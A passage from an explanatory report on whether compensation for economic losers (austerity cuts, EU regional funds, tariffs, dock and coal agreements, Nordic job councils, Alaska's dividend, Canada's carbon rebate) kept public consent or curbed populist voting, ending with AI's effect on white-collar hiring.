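Places that voted heavily for UKIP later voted heavily to leave the EU. Fetzer uses this link to calculate that the Leave vote would have been at least 6 points lower without austerity. A fall of 2 points would have reversed the result. This calculation is less certain than the estimate of austerity's effect on UKIP's vote, because some voters who switched from the Conservatives to UKIP over the cuts may already have disliked the EU and would have voted Leave anyway.

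Fetzer also used repeated interviews with the same people between 2009 and 2015. One reform, known as the bedroom tax, cut housing benefit for social housing tenants with a spare bedroom. Some moved to smaller homes and others fell behind with the rent. After the cut began, affected households became more likely to support UKIP. People who lost benefits also became more likely to feel that officials didn't care and that their vote made no difference. A long-standing dislike of the EU can't explain these changes, because it would have affected their answers before the cut too.

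Until 2010, according to Fetzer, benefits made up for part of the growing pay gap between people with few qualifications and everyone else, but after that they stopped keeping pace. Import competition may therefore have caused some of the discontent that austerity then turned into Leave votes.

### European money for poor regions

Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2022) point out in *Populist Voting and Losers' Discontent* that even if cutting benefits helps populists, spending more will not necessarily hurt them. They tested whether it does using the EU's regional funds, which pay for roads, training and support for businesses. The EU gives by far the most to regions where income per person is below 75% of the EU average, so towns on either side of a regional border can receive very different amounts.

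Five southern Italian regions qualified between 2007 and 2013. Albanese and colleagues compared towns just inside this area's border with towns just outside it. The two groups had similar exposure to imports, robots, immigration and spending cuts, and had voted similarly in the past. Towns inside the border received about €125 per person a year, or 0.7% of average local income.

Albanese and colleagues studied Italy's 2013 general election, when the Five Star Movement first broke through nationally. They used political scientists' ratings to score each party by how strongly it attacked the elite, then averaged the scores in each town, weighted by votes. A town that split evenly between a party scoring 90 and one scoring 50 would get 70. The funds lowered the average town's score by about 9%. That doesn't mean 9% fewer populist votes, because even mainstream parties score above zero.

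Populist parties received fewer votes in the funded towns, but other parties did not receive more. Some people who would have voted for populists apparently stayed at home. The researchers reported in a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study that the funds reduced turnout by 9 percentage points. The funds also did not lead people to vote for parties that were more pro-European, so voters seem to have become less angry but not grateful.

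Gold and Lehr (2025), in *Paying Off Populism*, found a similar effect across the EU in European Parliament elections between 1999 and 2019. They compared regions just below the 75% threshold for funding with regions just above it. They also looked at western European regions that lost their funding in 2007 because poorer countries had joined the EU and lowered its average income. Finally, they compared local areas with the same income, some of which qualified for funding only because they belonged to poorer regions. All three comparisons indicate that funding reduced the far-right vote, by about 2.5 percentage points, but had no effect on the far-left vote.

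This effect is large relative to the extra funding. Between 2014 and 2020, regions below the threshold received about €1,350 per person in total and other regions about €300, a difference of roughly €150 per person a year.

British voters responded differently. West Wales received large amounts of EU money, but Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020), in *It's not about the money*, found that the money had no effect on the Brexit vote on average. It reduced hostility to the EU only where local job prospects had improved. In an LSE summary, they write that heavily funded areas come to like the EU more "if (and only if)" people see visible improvements. The average result is better supported than this condition, because places where jobs were growing might have been friendlier to the EU whatever had caused the growth.

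The Italian and Welsh results may be compatible because Italians were choosing a national government, while Britons were voting on EU membership. Aid that calms people without making them fonder of the EU could lower the populist vote in a general election but have no effect on a membership referendum. Many people in Wales were also unaware of any EU aid they could be grateful for. A study that matched EU spending in Wales to surveys of local residents found that very few had heard of any EU spending in their area, and that those who had did not necessarily live where the EU spent most.

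The people who do notice such spending may not be the ones who lost out. *A False Promise for the Left Behind* (Lang and Lattmann, 2026) combines EU-wide surveys of 1.4 million people since 1990 with an experiment in Germany in which some participants were told about the funds. In both, the funds reduced hostility to the EU only among people with senior jobs, high incomes or a lot of education. Lang and Lattmann think this is because companies have to apply for the money, so the managers who fill in the forms know where it came from, but a worker who gets a job as a result may never find out.

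That is hard to reconcile with a fall in the far-right vote, since far-right parties draw much of their support from people with less education. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and a person can stop voting for the far right without thinking any better of the EU.

### A thousand dollars a month

Regional funds reach most people indirectly, through a new road or an employer's grant, but a randomised trial in the United States gave people money directly. For three years, non-profit organisations paid 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' average household income was $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, so the larger payment was worth about 40% of it.

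The money had almost no effect on recipients' politics, according to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Vivalt and colleagues, 2024). Recipients were no more likely to vote than the control group. People with higher incomes usually vote more, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of that size. Party loyalty, trust in government, support for democracy and most views on policy did not change either.

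There were a few exceptions. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the research team's own summary, reports that recipients came to like their state's governor more. Their feelings towards their own racial group and other groups also warmed by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers suspect that the money improved recipients' mood, which made them view even people who had nothing to do with the money more favourably. There is also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

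This is the best-controlled study of how income affects political views, but it does not directly test compensation. The participants were poor, and many had probably never lost a job to trade or automation. The money also came from a charity, so they had no politician to credit for it.

Whether voters credit the government for compensation seems to matter a great deal. In Uruguay, the government gave cash to poor households whose score on a measure of need passed a cutoff. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, compared households on either side of the cutoff. Those that received the money were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect lasted after the payments ended.

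Compensation can strengthen populists if they are in government and get the credit for it. In Poland, support for the ruling populist party, Law and Justice, grew more in municipalities that received more money per person from its new child benefit.

Whether people hold a government responsible seems to matter at least as much as whether they gain or lose money. The Uruguayan payments changed political opinions even though they were a gain. People may react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it, but comparing the British cuts with the American trial can't show this, because the British cuts also came from a government that people could blame.

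### Generous welfare states

If compensation works, workers whose jobs are threatened by automation should be less drawn to populists in countries that support them well. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) tested this with 20 waves of an international survey. Some countries had responded to the decline of industrial work with early retirement, some with more public services and some with stronger job protection.

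Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left, and also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. Their country's compensation policies made little difference. Where spending and job protection did have an effect, they increased both kinds of voting.

IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a short summary of Gingrich's work, distinguishes between losing income, which moves people to the left, and losing status, which moves them to the populist right. Early retirement may give a former machinist a decent income, but it also confirms that machinists are no longer needed. The distinction would fit Kurer's finding that many of the routine workers drawn to right-wing populists still had their jobs. IFOW concludes that governments should create new winners and not just compensate losers.

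Gingrich's results count against the view that a generous welfare state prevents populism, but they don't show that compensation causes populism. Governments may spend more where the losses are worse. Many countries with generous welfare states also have voting systems that make it easier for small parties to win seats, which gives discontented workers more populist parties to choose from. Researchers can't easily separate these influences by comparing countries, whereas Fetzer and Albanese and colleagues each compared places within one country.

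### Tariffs that won votes without creating jobs

The trade war of 2018–2019 gave many American workers tariff protection rather than money. Average US tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21.0%, and Donald Trump promised that the tariffs would bring manufacturing jobs back. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) examined how jobs and votes changed in 722 commuting zones.

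They measured each area's protection with a shift-share design like the one used for Chinese imports. In simplified form,

protection of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs × share of its output sold in the US × targeted countries' share of US purchases × tariff increase in %)

Suppose 5% of an area's jobs are in furniture, the industry sells 80% of its output at home, China supplies 10% of the furniture Americans buy, and the tariff rises by 20%. The area's protection is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.08, which is close to the average for areas that the China shock hit hard.

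By the end of 2023, import tariffs had raised the share of people in work by an estimated 0.07 percentage points in the average area, too small a rise to distinguish from zero. Pay did not clearly rise either. Incomes in protected areas grew slightly in the first two years, but about two thirds of the gain went to owners of businesses and other capital, and the gain later faded.

The tariffs reduced imports, and sales in protected industries rose. But at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and companies increased their spending on machinery much more than on wages. A policy meant to bring back factory jobs may therefore have encouraged some automation.

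The tariffs on imports still raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.81 percentage points across the 2020 and 2024 elections. For the imaginary furniture area, the gain would be about 1 point. Residents of protected areas also became more likely to call themselves Republicans and less likely to call themselves Democrats.

These areas already leaned Republican, so Autor and colleagues adjusted for how each had voted in 2016 and how its vote had been changing since 2012. The estimate is statistically significant, but not by much. They calculate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 but still won the presidency, because he would have carried Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes.

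Earlier studies found that the trade war cost Republicans votes in the 2018 midterm elections, mainly where other countries had retaliated against American exports. Autor and colleagues find that retaliation had little effect on the presidential vote in 2020 and 2024. The results differ partly because Autor and colleagues include the 2019 tariffs and use more detailed industry data.

People rewarded a policy that had not made them better off, and they do not seem to have wrongly believed that it had. In surveys, people in protected areas were no more likely than others to report that their household income had risen. People in more protected states also did not search the internet for "tariffs" more often, which suggests that they were not paying more attention to the policy.

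Autor and colleagues think voters rewarded Trump for standing up to China. In a national poll from August 2019, 86% of Republican voters agreed the US had to confront China over trade, and 80% supported the tariffs. Yet 60% of them said American consumers were paying for the tariffs, and 37% said the tariffs hurt the US more than China. Many people seem to have backed the policy while knowing it cost them money.

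This explanation is plausible, but the tests don't rule out the possibility that people hope to benefit later. A survey question about last year's income doesn't measure that hope. Someone whose pay hasn't changed may still believe that a tariff will save the local factory, or that the next round of tariffs will bring jobs.

Autor and colleagues also point out that Trump's gains were largest where the China shock had been worst. The trade war as a whole added 1.07 percentage points to the Republican share in these areas and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the hard-hit areas had also received more than twice as much tariff protection, so the Republican share would have risen about twice as much there even if voters everywhere had responded to a given tariff in the same way. The comparison therefore shows that the tariffs won votes in the hard-hit areas, but not that people there were especially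 eager to see someone confront China.

### Farmers and the trade war

When China retaliated with tariffs on American farm products, the US government did compensate farmers, paying them more than $23 billion through the Market Facilitation Program between late 2018 and early 2020. This was about 70% of what Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had spent on workers in nearly half a century. Farmers did not have to prove that trade had harmed them individually, because payments depended mainly on what they grew and how much. The president could also make the payments without asking Congress.

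The payments did not always match the damage. North Dakota and Montana received large payments per person although retaliation had hardly affected them. Jares and Malhotra (2024) explain in *Policy Impact and Voter Mobilization* that many individual farmers also received far too much or too little. Retaliation lowered the price of soybeans by about 9%, but soybean farmers received payments worth 16.5% of the expected price. The price of corn fell by about 3%, and corn farmers received 0.3%. Farmers had already planted nearly all of both crops when China announced its tariffs, so they could not switch to the better-paid crop that year.

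These differences were large enough for farmers to notice. A typical Iowa farm growing equal areas of corn and soybeans lost the equivalent of 27% of its net income to retaliation and received payments worth 37%. In a survey, farmers who had benefited more from the programme were more likely to call it helpful. But when Jares and Malhotra used the crop differences to compare more than 165,000 registered voters, they found that better compensation had almost no effect on whether farmers voted in the 2018 midterms or donated to campaigns.

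Jares and Malhotra did not measure which party the farmers voted for, but Autor and colleagues found that areas with larger farm payments moved towards Trump. The payments raised Trump's vote share by 0.04 percentage points in the average area, compared with 0.81 for the tariffs. Farm payments went to relatively few places, and their effect on votes was larger where the payments were large, so these averages do not show that voters prefer tariffs to money.

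The better evidence that people value being defended is that the tariffs won votes without raising their incomes. Farmers' behaviour also suggests this, since they became more politically active relative to the rest of the electorate during the trade war, whether they had received too little compensation or too much. In a survey of Midwestern farmers that Autor and colleagues cite, only 30% opposed the tariffs, although 76% thought that farmers were bearing the brunt of China's response.

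A government that wants to keep the support of people who lose from a change has reason to care about how it compensates them as well as how much. Money that arrives through an employer's grant or an anonymous fund may help them without changing their politics. A politician who visibly takes their side can win their votes with a policy that doesn't help them, and then has little reason to replace it with one that does.

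## Compensation schemes that kept or lost public consent

Trump's tariffs won votes in places that Chinese imports had hurt because he promised they would reverse the change. A government that wants a change to go ahead instead needs *public consent*, meaning that the people affected continue to accept the change. Opinion polls are weak evidence of consent. Votes, ratified agreements and schemes that stay in place after another party takes power are better evidence.

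One can judge whether a compensation scheme kept public consent by asking whether the people who stood to lose agreed to it, whether it survived changes of government, and whether the change it accompanied went ahead. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) accompanied trade agreements that went ahead, but displaced workers never voted on it and Congress eventually let it lapse. Populist voting is a separate matter, since workers may accept new machines and still vote for a populist party because of immigration.

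### Two bargains over machines on the docks

In 1960 dockworkers on the US West Coast still moved much of the cargo by hand. Their union had won rules that limited how much a crane could lift in one load, set the number of workers in a gang and sometimes made them handle the same cargo twice. The rules protected jobs, but they also gave employers much less reason to buy machinery.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to use labour-saving devices and ended their obligation to hire "unnecessary men". In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund they would run jointly with the union. With $1.5 million already set aside, the total came to $29 million.

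The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement, and it guaranteed every fully registered dockworker pay for a minimum number of hours a week. If the guarantee was 35 hours and a new crane cut someone's average week to 28, the fund would pay for the missing seven. But it would not cover hours lost to a recession. If the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion, so the employers knew the maximum they might have to pay.

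Both sides could also enforce the deal. The employers paid year by year while they mechanised, so the union could still close the ports if the money stopped. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's contribution to the fund.

Both sides ratified the agreement, and mechanisation went ahead. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* dates the change in dock work between Bellingham, Washington, and San Diego to January 1961. In a letter about a disputed terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) traced the port's acceptance of containers to the 1960 agreement and added that more recent contracts allowed automation too. The association represents employers, who had an obvious interest in presenting it this way.

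The workers' consent didn't last. In July 1971, 15,000 dockworkers began the first coast-wide strike in 23 years. They wanted more job security, and the two sides had to negotiate a new pay guarantee and decide who would pack and unpack containers.

The 1960 guarantee also covered only people who were already fully registered. As they retired, it protected fewer people. The younger people who would otherwise have replaced them were displaced too, but they were promised nothing and had no vote on the agreement.

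Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts later made nearly the opposite bargain. In October 2024, 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. They suspended it after employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The raise did not settle the dispute over automation. The union feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members, while port operators complained that American ports were falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

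Talks broke down again in November. In December President-elect Donald Trump took the union's side. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* quotes him as writing that the money automation saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm it causes for American Workers."

The dockworkers' union and port employers settled in January 2025. Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) explains that the contract gives ports more freedom to bring in new technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, and rules out full automation. Nearly 99% of union members voted for it, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), and it runs until September 2030. The workers clearly consented, but the contract they accepted ruled out much of the change.

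The $29 million fund won union consent to mechanization in 1960, but the 62% raise did not. One likely reason is that a raise is worth nothing to someone whose job disappears, whereas the 1960 fund paid workers when machines reduced their hours. The East Coast union also had the president-elect's support, so it had less reason to give way.

### Spain's coal agreement

Spain's coal industry employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-twentieth century and fewer than 1,700 by 2017. It depended on subsidies, which a 2010 EU decision allowed only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. The Socialist government that took office in June 2018 wanted to close them quickly.

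Teresa Ribera, the minister responsible, spent six weeks negotiating with unions, mining companies and provincial governments. In October 2018 they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger ones would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for every year they had worked, and retraining for jobs in green industries. The government also promised to invest in new businesses and repair the landscape in the mining towns. The package was worth €250 million over 2019 to 2027. *Just Transition Agreement* (2025), a summary by the union federation IndustriAll Europe, adds that the agreement created a labour pool for people who had lost their jobs.

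A general election followed in April 2019. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) uses it to test whether voters approved, comparing 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces over five elections. The Socialists' vote share had moved in parallel in the two groups until 2016, but in 2019 it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities.

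That is a modest gain, but for most governments that close a town's main industry, even avoiding a loss of votes would be a good result. In an earlier Spanish study that Bolet and colleagues cite, the governing party lost 1.6 points in municipalities where a company had moved work abroad.

The payments to miners don't seem to explain the gain, because it was no larger in municipalities where more of the residents were miners. Bolet and colleagues think the investment in the towns mattered more, and that unions helped by explaining the deal at local meetings and endorsing it. The Socialists gained about 1.8 points more in the mining municipalities of Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in those of León and Teruel, where about 20% did. This is weak evidence that unions helped, since it compares one province with two others that may differ from it in many other ways.

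In interviews, union and business negotiators said they would have preferred a slower closure but respected the minister for being honest about the date. They had little leverage because the EU was pressing Spain to end the subsidies anyway. The government could therefore present itself as helping miners through a closure that others had forced on them.

The election took place eight months before the deadline for closing the mines, so the study measures how people voted after hearing the promise, not how they felt once the jobs had gone. The transition did go ahead, and coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. Political conditions have favoured the agreement. Three parties abstained when parliament made it law, and the prime minister who had negotiated it stayed in office after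 the 2023 election, so it did not face a hostile government in its first years.

### Germany's coal regions

Germany promised 160 times as much as Spain, for a much larger industry. A commission that included companies, unions, environmental groups and the affected regions recommended ending coal power by 2038, and parliament wrote that deadline into law in 2020. A companion law committed €40 billion to four coal regions for infrastructure, research, public offices and business development, according to *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026). The same paper reports that governments closing coal mines and power plants across Europe have used early retirement more than any other measure for workers.

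Evidence on how voters react to such closures comes mainly from North Rhine-Westphalia, the western state that includes the Ruhr. *Asymmetric backlash against structural economic change* (Stutzmann, 2025) studies mines and power plants that closed there between 2007 and 2022. Workers received compensation, and unions took part in the decisions. If compensation and union participation are enough to prevent a backlash, there should have been none in the affected towns.

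Coal closures in Germany were followed by a mild political backlash. In state elections, the Social Democrats, the party most closely associated with coal workers, lost about 1 percentage point in towns with a closure compared with similar towns without one, according to Stutzmann's appendix. The share of people who didn't vote rose by about 1.3 points. The vote for Alternative for Germany (AfD), the main radical-right party, did not clearly change. The Social Democrats lost support even though closures had no clear effect on employment or purchasing power in the same comparison. Stutzmann attributes the losses to a feeling of economic deprivation and to disappointment with the party that was supposed to defend coal.

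The German and Spanish results are opposite, perhaps partly because of timing. Spanish miners voted soon after the promise was made and before their mines shut, while Stutzmann measured elections after each closure, sometimes years later. These studies aren't enough to confirm that timing matters, because the countries and parties also differ. Stutzmann's results also provide little evidence about the €40 billion, since 19 of the 21 towns had their first closure before the 2020 law.

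A harder case is Lusatia, a lignite-mining region on the Polish border. The Local's *Proud of our tradition* (2024) reports that the government pledged about €17 billion there. Brandenburg's part of the region is due by law to receive €10.3 billion by 2038, according to Wirtschaftsregion Lausitz (2025), a regional development company. The state government controls some of this money and the federal government invests the rest directly.

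In August 2019 the federal cabinet approved the regional aid five days before state elections in Brandenburg and Saxony, a coincidence that Recharge called curious. The AfD nevertheless did clearly better in Lusatia than in either state as a whole, according to bpb (2020), Germany's federal agency for civic education.

The AfD's success does not show that the aid failed, because Lusatia's decline began long before the coal law. ProPublica's *What Germany’s Effort to Leave Coal Behind Can Teach the U.S* reports that the town of Hoyerswerda has lost more than half of its 70,000 inhabitants and that Cottbus, the largest city, has shrunk from about 130,000 people just before the fall of the Berlin Wall to fewer than 100,000. Money for jobs that will disappear by 2038 does not bring back the jobs and neighbours that people lost in the 1990s. Survey data in *The Coal Phase-out in Germany and Its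 Regional Impact on Economic Worries* show that between 2016 and 2021 people in lignite regions were no more worried about the economy than other Germans, which also suggests that the coal exit was not the main reason people supported the AfD.

Some of the money may have reduced support for the AfD. Social Europe's *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands* summarises a study of regional programmes that began in 2020. The AfD's vote share was 0.23 percentage points lower in counties that received one standard deviation more infrastructure funding. Spending on business development had no clear effect, and programmes to promote democracy had no effect. The reduction is tiny compared with the party's 27% in Brandenburg polls in 2024, although it was concentrated in the regions under most pressure.

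The federal government also weakened its own promise. In 2021 a new coalition said it would "ideally" end coal power by 2030, eight years earlier than planned. Mayors in the coal regions protested. One complained that little had happened since the original deal and that subsidies were going to the wrong places, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Coal region mayors criticise new German government’s faster 2030 phase-out plan*. *Germany bids farewell to coal*, a report from the Polish research institute OSW, treats time, as well as money, as a condition of the mining regions' acceptance. If so, an earlier date takes away part of the compensation even when the budget stays the same.

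Germany has kept its transition away from coal going without winning over the people of Lusatia. The aid and the 2038 deadline have outlasted the government that introduced them, and coal continues to decline.

### Denmark and Sweden

Danish and Swedish workers can get help whatever cost them their jobs, which avoids the slow investigations that hampered TAA.

Denmark's system is called *flexicurity*, a blend of flexibility and security. Employers can dismiss people fairly easily. In return, members of an unemployment insurance fund can draw benefits of up to 90% of their previous pay, although a cap makes the rate much lower for well-paid workers. The authorities expect recipients to look for work or train. Unions run many of the funds, and taxpayers cover much of the cost. The bargain rests on an 1899 settlement in which employers recognized the unions and unions accepted the employers'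 right to manage.

The system has survived governments of the left and the right, but it has become less generous. In 2010 a centre-right government cut the maximum benefit period from four years to two, with the votes of the Danish People's Party, a right-wing populist party that presented itself as a defender of the welfare state. Backing the cut evidently did not destroy the party's support, since it won 21% of the vote in 2015, though its support collapsed at later elections.

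Sweden relies on job security councils, which employers and unions set up through collective agreements, to help workers who lose their jobs. According to TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, employers contribute about 0.3% of payroll, which both sides count as part of the annual pay settlement. For someone earning 400,000 kronor a year, that is 1,200 kronor. In effect, workers accept slightly smaller raises in exchange for this help.

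The councils provide advisers, training and help with job searches. Government Executive (2017) describes a 45-year-old woman whose adviser offered to pay for classes and reassured her whenever she doubted that anyone would hire her. She soon found work at a turbine manufacturer. The OECD's *Back to Work* found that Swedish workers get help much faster than those in other rich countries, but that the system treats different workers very unequally.

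More than 85% of displaced Swedish workers find a new job within a year, according to Government Executive. Apolitical puts the figure for blue-collar workers at 80%, compared with about 50% for displaced workers in the United States and Canada. Around half of the Swedes find work at the same skill level, 24% find more skilled work and 17% less skilled work. Only 2% move to another area.

These figures don't show how much of the success is due to the councils. Sweden also has a well-trained workforce and a public employment service, and nobody has assigned workers to councils at random. A new job may also pay less than the old one. SNS's *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023) reports that the harm from a layoff lasts for many years. Older, less educated factory workers in rural areas suffer most, especially when a layoff is large compared with the local labour market.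 SNS argues that because it is easy to predict who will suffer, the authorities could direct extra help to these people as soon as they receive notice.

Populists have also gained support in Sweden. The Sweden Democrats won 5.7% of the vote in 2010, when they first entered parliament, and 20.5% in 2022, when they became the second-largest party. This agrees with Gingrich's findings on generous welfare states, but the Swedish and Danish parties campaigned mainly on immigration, not against machinery or imports. Both countries have kept their markets open and their companies free to automate, so their systems may have preserved consent to economic change while doing little about other grievances.

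### Alaska's oil dividend

A government can also pay everyone, so that it doesn't have to decide who has lost. Alaska has done this since 1982, so it is a common model for proposals to share income from AI through a public fund.

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for the right to drill at Prudhoe Bay. State politicians spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans thought they had wasted it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal, and part of the earnings pays for an annual dividend to almost every resident, including children.

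The Alaska Permanent Fund's first dividend was $1,000, and the payments quickly became politically very hard to cut. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, even if dividends were paid first. The dividend has continued under governors of both parties, and Alaska still produces oil.

However, the constitution protects only the fund, not the dividend, which is set by ordinary law. When oil prices fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment, reducing it to $1,022. A year later, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature has to approve the money each year and that a governor may veto it. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had missed. But lawmakers did not want to cut schools and other services deeply enough to pay for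 it. They have argued over the amount almost every year since, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans notice a cut to their oil dividend because it arrives every autumn under its own name, and they know which politicians to blame. This gives the dividend more protection than most compensation has, though evidently less than a constitutional guarantee would. The dividend is little guide to whether compensation wins the consent of people who have lost out, because most recipients hadn't lost anything when the oil began to flow. An equal payment would also give a displaced worker the same amount as the owner of the company that automated the job.

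### Canada's carbon rebate

In 2019 Canada's federal government began taxing carbon in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. To keep households' support, it returned the direct proceeds to the province they came from, mostly as payments based only on household size and whether the household was rural. About 80% of households were expected to receive more in rebates than they paid in tax. Most households were therefore actually compensated, whereas the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that compensation be possible.

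Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Soon after the first rebates, only 55% of people in Ontario knew that they had received one, compared with 75% in Saskatchewan. The average respondent also underestimated the amount, guessing $149 in Ontario, where the true figure was $217, and $268 in Saskatchewan, where it was $444. The payment came as a credit on the annual tax return of one adult per household, where it was easy to miss.

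Over the five surveys, support for carbon pricing hardly changed in Ontario and rose by 5 points in Saskatchewan, but only to 32%. Mildenberger and colleagues then tested whether people would like the policy more if they knew how large their rebate was. They showed half of the respondents in the two provinces a copy of their own tax return with the correct rebate marked. These people raised their estimates of the rebate but did not become more favourable to the tax. They also became more likely to think that the rebate didn't cover what the tax cost them. This shift was concentrated among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax. Perhaps the exact figure looked small compared with the cost they had imagined.

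Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax revenue to residents as a discount on their health insurance, but 85% of those surveyed did not know this. Showing people the discount made them slightly more favourable to the existing tax, but not to raising it. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the discount.

Canada later switched to quarterly payments and renamed them the Canada Carbon Rebate. The rebate's visibility also depended on how banks labelled the deposit. The Globe and Mail's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover* found that, under the rebate's earlier name, seven banks used terms such as "Canada CAI" or "EFT Credit Canada", which gave customers almost no idea what the payment was. The tax was harder to overlook, because drivers thought of it whenever they filled up, and the Conservatives campaigned against it for years.

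Mark Carney became Canada's prime minister in March 2025 and abolished the consumer carbon tax within hours, according to Narcity's *Mark Carney just axed the carbon tax*. His own Liberal Party had introduced the tax, but he said on social media that it had become "too divisive", according to blogTO's *What you need to do to get your final Canadian carbon tax* (2025). The charge ended on 1 April, and the last rebates, worth up to $456 for a family of four before a rural supplement, went out from 22 April. Large industrial emitters still have to pay for their pollution, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

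The compensation did reach people, but the policy still fell. Better labels might have helped, but the experiment gives little reason to think they would have saved the policy. People judged the rebate largely by party loyalty, and those who gained from it were scattered across the country with no organisation to defend it. The Liberals could drop the policy without breaking an agreement or facing a union.

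### What the cases have in common

| Scheme | When help comes | Visibility | Bargaining power | Earmarked money | Place and standing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | While employers mechanise | High | Strong, since workers can close ports | Yes, in a joint fund | Keeps the union's role in dock work | Workers ratified it and machines came in |
| East Coast docks, 2025 | As raises over six years | High | Strong | No separate fund | Protects jobs themselves | Workers ratified it, but without full automation |
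| Spanish coal, 2018 | Agreed before closure | High in mining towns | Weak, but unions take part | Yes | Invests in mining towns | Coal declined and the governing party gained votes |
| German coal regions, 2020 | Starts years before the final exit, but slowly | Uncertain | Fairly strong, through companies, unions and states | Yes, fixed in law | Invests in regions | The exit continues, but the AfD is strong in Lusatia |
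| Danish flexicurity | Soon after job loss | High for those who use it | Strong unions | Partly, through insurance funds | Little | Survives with shorter benefits |
| Swedish job councils | At or soon after notice | High for those who use it | Strong unions | Yes, from payroll | Personal advice, but little for places | Survives alongside a large populist party |
| Alaska dividend | Every year | Very high | Every voter | The fund is protected, the dividend is not | None | Survives with repeated cuts |
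| Canadian carbon rebate | From the tax's first year | Low | Weak and scattered | Yes, from the tax | Rural supplement | Ended with the consumer tax |

The most consistent difference between the schemes that lasted and those that didn't is that the recipients of the lasting ones kept their bargaining power. Dockworkers could strike again, Nordic unions negotiate every few years, and Alaskans can vote out a governor who cuts their cheque. The theory of the commitment problem would predict this pattern. Spain looks like an exception, since the miners had little power left, but its promise was cheap to keep because it covered just 1,677 workers, and the government that made it stayed in office to pay for it.

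The schemes that kept public consent also tended to help workers early. The West Coast employers paid compensation while they mechanised, Spain agreed its terms before closing the mines, and Sweden's councils step in before a dismissed worker has been unemployed for long. In Germany, the complaint was that the exit date was brought forward faster than the aid arrived.

Earmarking seems to give compensation schemes only limited protection. It stops a finance minister from quietly spending the money on something else, but it could not protect Canada's rebate once the government abolished the tax that funded it. Visibility seems to help where people already like a scheme, as in Alaska, and to do little where they have decided against the policy behind it. Regional investment also has a mixed record. It probably helped in Spain, but in Lusatia it came to a region that had been losing people for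 thirty years.

These eight cases are too few to test which combination of features keeps public consent, since five features that a scheme either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways. People also write about these cases because of how they turned out, and they seldom study agreements that failed before anyone signed them. Most of the successes come from places with strong unions or plenty of public money, which might have kept consent by other means. Nobody knows whether the West Coast dockworkers accepted machines because of the fund, or because a union strong enough to win such a fund could also persuade its members to accept the machines.

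## How AI job loss would differ from the trade shock

The West Coast dockworkers' fund of 1960 paid nothing to the young people whom the ports no longer needed to hire. If AI has begun to reduce employment in the United States, it has also done so mostly by reducing hiring. At the end of 2026, employers were laying off few people because of AI, but they had hired fewer people for office jobs than past trends would predict.

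### Few layoffs and missing hires

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* concludes that the shortfall comes from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

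Estimates of the number of missing jobs depend on how many jobs one thinks there would otherwise have been. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, uses a different baseline and estimates that three million jobs are missing from five office-based industries, including finance and professional services. Neither estimate isolates the effect of AI. The November study lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes.

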